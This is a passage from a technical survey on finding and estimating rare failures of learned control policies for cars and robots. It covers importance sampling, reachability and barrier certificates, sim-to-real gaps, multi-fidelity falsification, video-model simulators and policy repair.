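For the car, q can be a normal distribution centred on 7.69 m/s² with the same standard deviation as p. About half of the runs now crash. A crash at 7.69 m/s² is 0.0088 times as likely under p as under q, so it counts as 0.0088 of a crash. One at 7.60 m/s² counts as 0.0005. The average weight of a crash is about 0.002, and since half the runs crash, the estimate is about 0.001. Reaching a relative error of 10% now takes about 350 runs.

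The tester has to know where to centre the proposal. A search for the most likely failure can find that point, which for the car is a deceleration just below 7.69 m/s².

The ideal proposal would be the failure distribution, which DiFS tries to sample from. Every run drawn from it would fail and have a weight of exactly P, so a single run would give the right answer. But the formula for that distribution's density includes P, the number the tester is trying to find.

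### Learning from weaker agents

In 2018, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind built a proposal distribution from a neural network that predicts the probability of failure f(x) from a starting condition x. Training such a network requires examples of failure, but good policies produce few. Their simulated humanoid, trained to stand without falling, fell about once in 110,000 episodes after fewer than 300,000 episodes of training.

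They therefore trained the predictor on data from earlier in the policy's training, when it failed more often. The predictor also received the policy's stage of training and the amount of random noise in its actions, so it could learn how the risk changed with both. To search for a failure, the program drew 1,000 or 10,000 starting conditions from their usual distribution and ran the policy only on the one with the highest predicted risk.

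To estimate the failure rate, they needed a proposal that also works when the same starting condition sometimes leads to failure and sometimes doesn't. The variance of the estimate then depends on

∫ p(x)² f(x) / q(x) dx,

which is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x). If the policy fails on one track in 4% of attempts and on an equally common track in 1%, the tester should run the first track twice as often, not four times. In practice the program draws a condition normally and runs it with probability √f(x). This saves time because the prediction costs far less than a rollout.

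The other task was driving on randomly generated tracks, where hitting a wall counted as a failure. The first two rows of the table give medians over five policies. The last two give the number of episodes needed to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence.

| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
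| To find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

In the median case, searching with the predictor took 198 times fewer episodes to find a failure in driving and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. Because the predictor also had to be trained, the search was only 27 times faster overall in driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid. The gains were smaller for estimating the failure rate, at 14-fold in driving and 34-fold for the humanoid, because an estimate has to account for every kind of failure, while a search needs to find only one.

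Uesato and colleagues could check these estimates because they could simulate 20 million ordinary episodes of the humanoid. They also used the method to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid policy saved at different points in training. Ordinary testing found no failures in 36 of them even after 500,000 episodes, so it could not rank those 36. The version chosen with the predictor failed less than a third as often as the one chosen by ordinary testing. Later versions were not always more reliable, so deploying the last one would have been a poor choice.

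The predictor does not have to give accurate probabilities. If it overstated every risk by the same factor, the search and the estimate would stay the same. But the method assumes that weaker versions of the policy fail in ways related to the failures of the final one. If the final policy has learned a new manoeuvre that fails in a way the weaker versions did not, the predictor may rate the conditions that cause the failure as safe, and the program will rarely test them. Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary tests alongside, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

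### Confident underestimates

A proposal that misses one kind of failure gives an estimate that is too low but looks precise. Suppose the car also skids off the road if its deceleration exceeds 8.31 m/s². Skidding is about as likely as hitting the wall, so the true failure probability is about 0.002. The proposal centred on 7.69 m/s² almost never produces such a high value, so 350 runs will still give an estimate of about 0.001 with an apparent relative error of 10%.

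In theory the estimate is still unbiased, because about one draw in three billion would cause a skid, and its weight of more than a million would make up for all the skids the other draws missed. In practice, no tester will run that many draws.

Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) got a similar result in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*. They simulated a diving F-16 whose automatic system levels the wings and then pulls up. The proposal covered 202 random numbers, which set the initial roll and pitch and the drift of two angle sensors. The aircraft could fail by hitting the ground or stalling, and the total probability of failure was about 0.0006.

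One proposal was a standard mixture of eight normal distributions, fitted with the cross-entropy method to the 20% of 10,000 samples that came closest to failure in each round. It produced only stalls. Over 50 repetitions, its estimates were on average 99.9% too low, and they varied so little that repeating the procedure gave no warning of the error. A coverage score did not reveal the problem either. It compared sensor errors rather than the resulting flights, and mixtures that missed the ground collisions scored higher than those that found both kinds of failure.

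The missing collisions may explain only part of the error. The same kind of mixture also gave estimates that were, on average, at least 99.7% too low on four mathematical test problems with 40 to 200 dimensions. In high dimensions the weights tend to become extremely uneven, so an estimate can depend almost entirely on samples that the proposal rarely draws.

Kruse and colleagues reduced the number of quantities the program has to fit. A full description of how 202 numbers vary together has 20,503 entries for each of the eight distributions, and only about 2,000 samples were available to fit them all. They instead assumed that most of the variation lies along eight directions and wrote each covariance matrix as

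C = σ²I + WWᵀ,

where W has 202 rows and 8 columns. This leaves 1,617 numbers per distribution. On the four test problems, the average error fell to between 0.1% and 2.4% with 30,000 runs. The estimates typically varied by 2% to 3%, compared with the 19% or so to be expected from counting failures in the same number of ordinary runs.

On the F-16, the new proposals found both stalls and ground collisions, but the better version's estimates were still 49% too low on average and varied widely. It used 69,000 runs on average. Counting failures in that many ordinary runs would have given a typical error of about 15%, so the simplest method would have been more accurate on this problem.

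A proposal can also fit the failures too closely. The car's crashes have an average deceleration of 7.66 m/s² and a standard deviation of only 0.026. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (Lorek, Nowak and colleagues, 2026) proves that a standard fitting method would choose a normal distribution with these values as the proposal. But as the deceleration falls, the density of this distribution shrinks much faster than that of the disturbance model. A typical crash has a weight of about 0.001, while one at 7.5 m/s² has a weight of about 400. At still lower decelerations, the weights grow so fast that the variance of the estimate is infinite.

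Lorek and colleagues prevent this for normally distributed disturbances. They show that the variance is finite if every distribution in the mixture has, in every direction, more than half the variance of the disturbance model. For the car, this means a standard deviation above 0.071 m/s². They also warn that a finite variance does not ensure an accurate estimate from a limited number of runs. For example, the proposal that missed the skids meets their condition, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Conversely, the infinite variance does little harm to the car's estimate, because only about one crash in 3,600 happens below 7.5 m/s².

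### Guarantees from a limited number of runs

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper bound that holds after any fixed number of weighted runs. First, they cap the weights. They draw a fraction α of the conditions from a proposal aimed at the failures and the rest from the ordinary distribution. A condition then has a weight of at most

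W = 1/(1 − α),

because the combined density is never less than 1 − α times the ordinary one. With α = 0.5, no run counts for more than two.

Let Z̄ be the weighted estimate and V the variance of the individual weighted results, which are zero for runs without a failure. With confidence 1 − β, the true failure probability is at most

Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)).

To prove this, Dietrich and colleagues divide the weighted results by W so that they lie between 0 and 1. They then apply the empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the observed variance to limit how far the average of such results can fall below its true value. Multiplying by W gives the bound.

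The second term is small when the proposal is good. The third is needed for the guarantee and does not depend on the results. For the car, with α = 0.5, 350 runs and 95% confidence, the third term alone is 4.9%, almost fifty times the true probability of hitting the wall. Plain counting would have given a bound of 0.9% from 350 runs without a failure. Reducing the third term to a tenth of the true probability takes about 165,000 runs. The term is so large because the guarantee has to allow for failures like the skids, which may not appear in any of the 350 runs.

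With enough runs, the weighted bound does better than plain counting. Dietrich and colleagues tested it on a car following another car. A simple model that assumed the car could brake at 8 m/s² had supplied a set of supposedly safe starting conditions. In the test, the car could brake at only 3 m/s². The failures, 0.85% of the total, lay in a thin strip at the edge of the set. With ten times as many runs, the gap to the true failure rate shrank by a factor of almost ten for the weighted bound and about three for plain counting.

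In another test, a simulated quadrotor that had to stay within a range of heights failed in about 1.37% of runs. With a million runs and a one-in-a-million chance of error, the weighted bound was 1.38% and the bound from counting was 1.43%. The million runs do not include those the program needed to find the failures.

Importance sampling is most valuable when the trials are physical. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used a learned risk score to choose 50 starting positions for a robot arm that puts a banana on a plate. The weighted failure rate was 11.2% for the original policy (95% interval 6.2% to 16.7%) and 3.7% for an improved system (1.3% to 6.6%). Fifty ordinary trials of the original policy would have given an interval of about 4% to 23%.

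They also report that, by a common measure of how uneven the weights are, the 50 trials were equivalent to only 12.4 equally weighted ones. This measure ignores which trials failed, so it can understate how much the trials reveal about the failure rate. But the intervals may be too narrow, because they come from repeatedly resampling the same 50 results and cannot reflect a kind of failure that never occurred in them.

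In simulation, the same team tested a policy for the Go2, a four-legged robot, on uneven ground. The policy failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 rollouts. At that rate, ordinary sampling would have produced about 43 failures in 120,000 rollouts, whereas sampling from the team's proposal distribution produced at least 681.

### Calculating every state the policy can reach

However large the sample, a failure rate estimated from it comes with some remaining doubt. *Reachability analysis* instead calculates all the states that the system could enter. Gupta and Hwang (2020), in *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, apply it to policies trained with a learned model:

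1. The program compares the model's predictions with recordings held back from its training, and estimates a range for the error in each component of the state.
2. Beginning with the whole set of permitted starting states, it calculates every state the policy could reach within a time limit if the error took any value in that range at any moment. This set is the *forward reachable tube*.
3. If the tube does not touch the unsafe region, the policy is safe from all those starting states.
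4. If it does, the program works backwards from the unsafe region to find which starting states could lead there. The engineer can still use the policy from the others.

Suppose the model predicts that the car decelerates at 8 m/s², with an error range of 0.2 m/s² either way. The car then needs between 24.4 and 25.6 m to stop, so the tube ends before the wall and the policy is safe. With an error range of 1 m/s² either way, the tube reaches the wall. Working backwards shows that, even with this larger error range, the policy is safe if the car starts at 19 m/s or less.

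Gupta and Hwang tested the method on a simulated ground robot and a simulated drone. Training had penalised collisions, but the tube touched an obstacle in both cases. They then used the backward calculation to find starting states from which the policy could still run safely.

The proof is valid only if the error range covers the true error in every state the policy can reach. Recordings held back from training come from the same source as the training recordings, so they may not reveal the largest errors. For the model learned from gentle braking, the estimated error range would be zero, so the analysis would certify the policy that hits the wall.

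Computing time also grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. Gupta and Hwang note that the software they used had handled problems with ten quantities, which they consider enough for most physical systems. Ten is far too few for ANYmal D. A grid with 100 points per quantity has 10,000 points for the car's distance and speed, but 10⁹⁰ for a state of 45 numbers.

### Barrier certificates

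A *barrier certificate* proves safety without following the system through time. It is a function B of the state that is nonnegative in every starting state and negative in every unsafe one. From any state where B is nonnegative, the policy must lead to another such state, so a rollout from a starting state can never reach an unsafe one.

For the car, B can be the distance that would remain after full braking, x − v²/16, where x is the distance to the wall and v is the speed. When the car approaches at 20 m/s, B falls to 1 m by the time the policy starts to brake, then stays at 1 m until the car stops. This assumes that the car decelerates at 8 m/s². If it decelerates at only 7 m/s², B keeps falling during braking and becomes negative before the car reaches the wall.

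The difficult part is showing that the condition on the next state holds everywhere, because this requires knowing how the system responds in every state on the safe side. If engineers learn both the policy and B from data, the condition may appear to hold on the training data but fail elsewhere, as *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) points out.

In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) use a weaker, probabilistic certificate that needs no model of the system. They record 1,000 rollouts of the policy and label each one safe or unsafe. They fit two certificates to these rollouts, one cautious and one generous, and obtain lower and upper bounds on the probability of a violation. They then train the policy further from starting states that lead into the region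 where the two certificates disagree.

For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the bounds were 11% and 41% before the extra training and 9% and 18% after it. For a cart balancing a pole, they narrowed from 21% and 48% to 10% and 15%. Even after the extra training, the bounds allow a violation in about one rollout in six. Unlike a count of failures, the certificates also indicate where in the state space the policy is safe.

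The true bounds may be wider, because the formula behind them seems too optimistic. For a certificate with one adjustable number and 1,000 rollouts without a violation, Prashant and Easwaran's simplified formula gives an upper bound of zero at their 99.9% confidence level, while the theorem they start from gives 0.7%.

They also assume that every starting state is safe and that the recorded rollouts are representative of those in deployment, so bounds computed from simulator rollouts apply only to that simulator.

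## Searching on a model when the real system differs

Most searches for failures run in a simulator, and the real system may respond differently. This difference can lead to *false failures*, which happen only in the simulator, and *missed failures*, which happen only in the real system.

### False failures and missed failures

In the model, the car decelerates at 8 m/s² and hits the wall if its sensor overestimates the distance by more than 1 m. If the real car decelerates at 9 m/s², it crashes only when the overestimate exceeds 3.8 m, so the failures the search finds with errors between 1 and 3.8 m would not happen in the real car. If the real car decelerates at 7 m/s², it crashes unless the sensor underestimates the distance by at least 2.6 m. That car crashes practically every time, but the tester would report a failure rate of 2.3%.

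A tester can detect a false failure by rerunning that one case on the real system. Missed failures are harder to find because they are among the cases that passed on the model, which usually far outnumber the cases that failed.

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, measured how often simulation results held on a test track in California. They built a detailed copy of the track in a simulator and had an autonomous car turn right while a pedestrian crossed hesitantly. The search varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. The researchers then repeated selected cases on the track with a real car and a dummy. Of the runs that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% (5 of 8) were also unsafe on the track, and the car hit the dummy. Of the runs that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also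 safe on the track.

With only eight runs, the true share of real failures could be anywhere from 24% to 91%. Even a small share of missed failures can matter more than a large share of false ones. If 100 of 10,000 simulated cases fail, the observed percentages would give about 38 false failures and 660 missed ones. The real number of missed failures would probably be lower, since many of the 9,900 passes would be easy cases.

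Running each failing case in several simulators can filter out false failures. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a failure of a driving system as valid only if it occurs in all three simulators used. This removes failures caused by a quirk of one simulator, but it also discards a real failure that only the most accurate simulator reproduces. It also cannot reveal a failure that none of the three reproduces.

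### Why the training model hides the failures it causes

Testing a policy in the same model it was trained in is especially likely to miss failures. Through model exploitation, training leads the policy to behaviour that the model wrongly predicts to be safe, and a search for failures in that model relies on the same wrong predictions.

Suppose training chooses among 1,000 candidate policies, 10 safe and 990 unsafe. The model classifies all the safe ones correctly but misclassifies 1% of the unsafe ones as safe. About 20 policies then look safe, and half of them are unsafe. All 20 would pass again if retested in the same model, but a second model with independent errors would reject nearly all the unsafe ones.

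A cleverer search does not help, because it looks where the model predicts the smallest margin. In the earlier two-lane example, a search that varies the lane finds crashes in the right lane, where the model is too pessimistic, and none in the left, where the real car always crashes. In Singh's audit of the ANYmal D simulators, policies that almost never fell in the model they were trained in fell in every test in a separate physics simulator.

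The second model has to be wrong in different places, however, and as Bastani and colleagues proved, training it separately does not ensure that.

### Choosing both the test and the simulator

An accurate second simulator is often too slow for thousands of tests. *Multi-fidelity Bayesian optimisation* combines many runs on faster, less accurate simulators with a few on the accurate one. *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2022) introduced this method for falsification with two simulators. *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2024) extended it to three.

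The method assumes that the robustness margins ρ in neighbouring simulators have a roughly linear relationship:

ρᵢ(x) = ηᵢ ρᵢ₋₁(x) + gapᵢ(x),

where x is the test case, simulator i is more accurate than simulator i − 1, ηᵢ is a constant, and a Gaussian process models the gap. For the car, a simulator with a deceleration of 8 m/s² gives a margin of 1 − e metres, and one with 7 m/s² gives −2.6 − e. Here η is 1 and the gap is −3.6 m everywhere, so a few expensive runs are enough to correct all the cheap ones.

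The search then works as follows:

1. The program runs random cases on every simulator, with fewer on the expensive ones, and fits the model above to the margins.
2. For each possible case and simulator, it calculates how much a run would be expected to reduce the uncertainty about where the lowest margin lies. It divides this by the cost of the run.
3. It runs the case on the simulator with the highest result, records a failure if the margin is negative, and updates the model.
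4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has used up its budget.

Suppose a run would reduce the uncertainty by 0.6 bits on the high-fidelity simulator and 0.1 bits on the low-fidelity one. If the high-fidelity run takes 20.8 times as much compute, as it did for a cart balancing a pole, the low-fidelity run gives more information per unit of compute. If the high-fidelity run takes only 4.5 times as much, as it did for a lunar lander, it gives more information per unit of compute.

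Shahrooei and colleagues compared the computation their method needed to find one confirmed failure with what ordinary Bayesian optimisation needed on the most accurate simulator alone. They tested versions with two and three simulators. The middle column gives the smaller and larger reductions from these versions, and the last column is for the two-simulator version.

| Task | Savings | Share of runs on the most accurate simulator |
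|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 32% and 50% | 23% |
| Lunar lander | 65% and 69% | 27% |
| Highway driving | 18% and 26% | 11% |
| Merging | 3% and 58% | 8% |
| Roundabout | 61% and 70% | 13% |

According to the text, the version with three simulators had the larger saving on the merging task. That version ran half its tests on the most computationally demanding simulator, so the two figures are probably swapped.

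The savings come from using less accurate simulators that take less computation per run. For the same number of runs, ordinary Bayesian optimisation on the accurate simulator found more real failures on every task except the lunar lander. Failures found on a less accurate simulator also need confirmation. A larger share of them proved real than when the search used only the less accurate simulators, by about 26% for the cart-pole and 30% for the lander.

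In these experiments, a failure counts as "real" if it also occurs in the most accurate simulator, which Shahrooei and colleagues also used to train the policies. The search therefore saves computing time but cannot detect model exploitation. Detecting that would require replacing the most accurate simulator with the real system or a simulator that wasn't used in training. The faster simulators also differed in more than precision. For the cart-pole, the fastest one pushed the cart with half the force, and in the merging task the other drivers were less aggressive.

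### Adapting a failure from a cheap simulator

When the tester varies disturbances at every step, a failing sequence from a cheap simulator often just misses in an accurate one, because the paths drift apart. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, repair such sequences with the *backward algorithm*, which learns a long task from one example by starting near its end:

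1. Adaptive stress testing finds a failure in the cheap simulator.
2. The program replays the same disturbances in the expensive simulator and stores the states along the way.
3. It starts new rollouts from a state ten steps before the end and trains the disturbance agent to cause a failure from there.
4. When the agent succeeds, the starting point moves four steps earlier. Training continues in this way back to the beginning.
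5. If the agent finds no failure within a fixed number of training rounds, the starting point moves back anyway. After five such moves in a row, the program rejects the original failure as false.

Each stage is easy because the agent has already learned what to do in later steps. Rejecting a false failure takes fairly little compute, since the first rollouts are short. However, the compute-intensive simulator must be able to start from a stored state.

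Koren and colleagues tested this on a car approaching a pedestrian at a crossing. The table gives the number of steps in the high-fidelity simulator before the first failure. In the last column, the agent starts with what it learned in the low-fidelity simulator.

| Simplification in the cheap simulator | Stress testing alone | Backward algorithm | With the earlier agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps five times as long | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 |
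| States rounded to one decimal | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 |
| No filter for sensor noise | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 |
| No simulation of the lidar | 135,000 | 6,330 | – |

When the agent started from scratch, the backward algorithm thus needed between 5% and 44% of the high-fidelity steps. It also needed 25,600 to 112,000 steps in the low-fidelity simulator, so it saves time only if those steps are much faster to compute. Reusing the earlier agent was faster here, but Koren and colleagues report that in other cases it found no failure while a new agent did. They suggest that the earlier agent had sometimes stopped exploring.

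When run on DriveSim, Nvidia's commercial driving simulator, the method found a failure after 4,060 steps, which took 10 hours. At that speed, 44,800 steps would take about 110 hours. The car used the same simple controller as in the other tests.

The backward algorithm can miss failures that exist only in the high-fidelity simulator. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that some of these may not closely resemble any failure in the low-fidelity simulator, and that starting from low-fidelity failures could make them harder to find. They consider this acceptable when the aim is to find one instructive failure, but warn that it could badly bias an estimate of the failure rate.

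### Predicting failure from edited photographs

A policy that acts on camera images can fail because of a new tablecloth or a change in the light, which are laborious to reproduce in a physics simulator. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, avoid simulating the robot altogether. Their method, RoboART, edits real photographs and checks how unfamiliar they look to the policy:

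1. An image generator edits photographs from the start of normal episodes, following an instruction such as "add a person close to the table". It makes four versions of each, and a second AI model picks the best or rejects them all.
2. The policy's neural network turns each edited image into a list of numbers, its internal representation of the scene. The program measures how far this is from the representations of the most similar training images.
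3. The program sets a threshold using normal images that it held back from training. If the policy normally succeeds in 65% of trials, it chooses the threshold so that about 35% of these images lie above it.
4. The predicted success rate in the new condition is the share of edited images below the threshold.

If 90 of 100 images with a raised table lie above the threshold, for example, the predicted success rate is 10%.

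Majumdar and colleagues tested two policies for a robot arm that grasps objects. Both had learned by imitation from more than 3,000 demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. The team ran over 500 hardware trials in twelve conditions: three colours of light, three table colours, four distracting objects, a person standing nearby and a different table height. On average, the predicted success rate differed from the measured one by 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for the other. The predicted ranking of conditions was also fairly accurate, with correlations of 0.8 and 0.7. The method correctly predicted that a person nearby would reduce the first policy's success rate only slightly, and that changing the table height by a few centimetres would reduce it much more. At the new height, the measured success rate fell from about 65% to 10%.

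Majumdar and colleagues consider an error of 0.19 roughly within the noise of about 20 trials per condition. That seems too generous, because random variation in 20 trials would produce an average error of at most about 0.09. By this standard, random variation could explain roughly all of the error in the predictions for the first policy, but not for the second.

The method uses only the first image of an episode, so it cannot detect changes that do not show there, such as a heavier object. It would miss the car's weak brakes, because the road looks the same whether the car can brake at 7 m/s² or 8. An unfamiliar image is also only a rough sign of failure. When Majumdar and colleagues used real photographs of the new conditions instead of edited ones, the average errors were 0.20 and 0.21, although they had only about 20 photographs per condition.

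### Running the policy in generated video

Unlike edited photographs, action-conditioned video models predict what the robot's cameras will show after each movement, so the policy can respond to the generated images and complete a whole episode. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a team at Google DeepMind fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings to predict the views of four cameras. They compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a two-armed robot's policy, all learned from human demonstrations.

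The simulator ranked the policies accurately on five familiar tasks, but it predicted lower success rates than the robot achieved. It also predicted which changes to the scene would hurt the best policy most. New objects to handle hurt it most, followed by a new background, and distracting toys hurt it least. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86.

The team also used the simulator to look for unsafe behaviour by adding hazards to the first image. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it closed it on a pair of scissors. The team recreated such scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. This shows that a video simulator can find real failures that would be dangerous to look for on hardware. But the team did not report how many predicted failures were false, or how many real ones the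 simulator missed. Episodes lasted only eight seconds, people scored the videos, and objects sometimes appeared in them from nowhere.

Ranking policies is a weaker test of a simulator than reproducing their failures. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven video simulators could reproduce failures, using a conventional simulator as the reference for most of the results. They ran five policies on 20 two-armed tasks and recorded whether each policy failed, why and at what stage. They also repeated the reference runs to see how much the results varied by chance. The table gives the correlations across the five policies.

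| | Success rate | Stage of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Best video simulator for success rates (DW05) | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Range of all seven | −0.31 to 0.60 | −0.12 to 0.10 |
| Repeated reference runs | 0.94 | 0.90 |

Even the simulator that best predicted which policies succeed did not accurately predict where in the task they fail. When arranging blocks by size, for example, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of reference episodes and while putting a block down in 16%. In the simulator DreamDojo, these rates were 6% and 46%, which would lead an engineer to work on the wrong skill.

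Zhang and colleagues then chose 60 pairs of similar scenes in which the policy's success rate was much lower in one scene than in the other. The video simulators understated the difference in 95.2% of comparisons. In the reference simulator, turning a bottle by 20 degrees reduced one policy's success rate from 100% to zero. Four video simulators predicted an increase, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points.

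Zhang and colleagues conclude that such simulators make policies look less sensitive to changes than they are. That may be true, but the test looked only at places where the reference dropped, so a simulator that showed the same collapse 20 degrees later would also count as understating the change. Either error is serious for falsification, because the search depends on knowing where success turns into failure.

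### Simulators that expect success

Many video simulators also predict success when an action should fail. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a model that produced a clean video of a robot lifting a milk carton, even though its input specified that the lift would fail. The paper attributes this to training data in which most attempts succeed. The ANYmal D simulators had the same problem because their training data lacked falls.

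A simulator's error in predicting success rates is largest for the worst policies. *DreamTrue* (2026) fits a straight line to the success rates that a baseline simulator predicted for four policies. The line gives a predicted success rate of about 18% for a policy that succeeds in 10% of trials. Training the simulator further on the consequences of different actions reduced its average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

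Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tried to correct the models' bias toward predicting success by adding failures to the training data. They altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip, and ran the altered versions to see which ones failed. They then trained existing models further on both the successes and the failures. On 484 action sequences known to fail, the share that a model rated as successes fell from 80% to between 30% and 43% in four training runs. In the run with the lowest share, though, the share of successful sequences that the model rated as failures rose from 31% to 38%.

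Xu and colleagues point out that a lower rate of false optimism does not by itself show that a simulator has improved. On one set of longer tasks, the model predicted failure for almost every sequence, so it rated only 2.5% of failing sequences as successes but also rated 99% of successful ones as failures.

The scoring can add bias too. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports that an automatic judge was more lenient than people and sometimes gave high scores to videos in which the scene had hardly changed. Whether the final result is too high or too low therefore depends on both the simulator and the judge. The Veo simulator underestimated success, while others overestimated it, so a tester needs real trials to know which way to correct the result.

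### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, make this correction with *prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method for combining many cheap predictions with a few reliable measurements. The tester runs a large number of cases in simulation, chooses n of them at random, and repeats those on the real robot. If Y is the real score of a case and f its simulated score, the estimate of the real average is

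(average of f over all cases) + (average of Y − f over the n paired cases).

Suppose the policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated cases. The tester also runs 50 of those cases on the robot, where the policy succeeds 60% of the time, compared with 78% for the same cases in simulation. Subtracting this 18-point difference from 80% gives an estimated real success rate of 62%. The estimate is unbiased however wrong the simulator is, because this correction measures the simulator's average error.

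A bad simulator instead makes the estimate less precise. With unlimited simulation, the variance of the estimate is about Var(Y − f)/n, compared with Var(Y)/n for the real trials alone. If real and simulated scores have the same variance σ² and a correlation of r, then

Var(Y − f) = 2σ²(1 − r),

which is smaller than σ² only if r exceeds 0.5. Below that, the tester would do better to ignore the simulator.

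Badithela and colleagues tested their version, SureSim, on a robot arm that picked up toy food and other objects. With 60 real trials and a correlation of 0.72 between real and simulated results, adding 700 simulated trials narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Real trials alone would have needed over 25% more effort for the same precision. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the saving was over 20%. When they left out the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulator no longer helped. More simulated trials cannot make up for a weak correlation. For the second policy, about 500 extra simulated trials gave nearly all the possible gain.

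Chance differences between paired simulated and real runs of the same case lower the correlation between their results. To limit this, Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed in simulation and reality, and averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions for each real one. Their guarantee assumes that all cases come from the same distribution. The extra simulated objects came from a different collection from the real ones, so the guarantee is only approximate there.

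An older method, *control variates*, multiplies the correction by a factor that depends on the measured correlation, so a poor simulator has less influence. Other researchers have used it for self-driving cars. But Badithela and colleagues found that its confidence intervals could contain the true value less often than the stated confidence level, because the method estimates this factor and the variance from the same few trials.

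Neither method solves the problem of rare failures that the simulator misses. If a robot fails in one real rollout in 1,000 and the simulator never reproduces the failure, 60 paired trials have a 94% chance of missing it too. If they do miss it, the correction for that failure is zero, and only the width of the interval indicates that it might exist.

### Spending a small budget of real trials

The best first test is a few ordinary rollouts of the finished policy on the real system, with precautions such as a foam wall. Model exploitation can make a policy fail nearly every time, as it does for the car with weak brakes, and a few trials are enough to reveal this. Five rollouts without a failure rule out failure rates above 45% with 95% confidence.

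The next trials should measure the part of the model that the policy depends on most. Braking fully from 10 m/s on an empty road would take 7.1 m instead of the 6.25 m that the model predicts. From that one safe test, the engineer can correct the model's deceleration and recalculate every simulated case. What to measure is less obvious for a robot with many joints, but good candidates are actions that the policy uses and that are missing from the training data.

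The tester can then rerun the most serious simulated failures on the real system, where each run either confirms a bug or exposes an error in the simulator. Some trials should go to cases that passed in simulation, because only these can reveal failures the simulator missed. *Mind the Gap!* (2021), a study with a small self-driving car, found that some failures appeared only in the physical world. It recommends starting with the simulated successes about which the driving network was most uncertain. This is better than choosing at random if the network tends to be more uncertain where it is more likely to fail, but it can overlook cases where the policy is confident and wrong.

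The formula for correcting simulated results requires a random sample, so trials chosen in these ways cannot be used in it directly. Badithela and colleagues suggest that future methods could sample more often where the simulator is least accurate and account for that choice. Until then, a tester who also wants a success rate has to run some trials on randomly chosen cases. Even if 60 such trials produced no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 4.9%, so a small number of trials is more useful for finding errors in the model than for proving that failures are rare.

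## Using the failures found to repair and monitor the policy

The right response to a failure depends on its cause. If the car hits the wall because its brakes are weaker than in the model, the engineer has to correct the model's deceleration before retraining, since more training in the same model will not help. If the failure also occurs in an accurate model, the engineer can retrain the policy, edit it directly or add a monitor that warns of similar failures.

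Correcting a learned simulator takes more than changing one number, and the policy may not benefit. Xu and colleagues improved their simulators' predictions by training them on failures. But using a corrected simulator to pick the best of several candidate actions had no statistically clear benefit, and on one set of tasks, improving the predictions made control worse.

### Retraining near the failure

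Retraining a policy on its failures can damage behaviour that already worked. *Counterexample-guided refinement*, which Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta introduced for reinforcement learning in 2021, therefore changes the policy mainly near the decisions that led to failure. Once Bayesian optimisation has found a set of failures (the counterexamples), the method works as follows:

1. In each failed rollout, the program finds the first state where the policy's action violates the specification.
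2. It trains a second policy from the states just before that point, with a reward that includes the robustness margin.
3. It keeps the second policy's actions only from rollouts that satisfy the whole specification.
4. It shifts the original policy towards those actions in small steps, because the training algorithm limits how far each update can move the policy.

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta compared the refined policy with three policies trained from scratch. The table gives the failures that a search of 200 rollouts found in each.

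| Policy | Cart-pole | Pendulum | Two-legged walker | Lunar lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a penalty for violations | 179 | 89 | 45 | 42 |
| Trained only on the failures | 52 | 102 | 145 | 18 |
| Trained on original and failing cases | 0 | 0 | 41 | 5 |
| Refined | 0 | 0 or 89 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's table reports 89 failures for the refined pendulum policy, but its text reports none. On the walker, training only on the failures produced the worst policy, because it did not retain the original policy's ordinary walking. Refinement took only 23% to 48% of the training steps needed to train a new policy on both failures and ordinary cases. However, the reports of zero failures come from the same kind of search that found the failures used for the repair.

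### Adding failing scenarios to training

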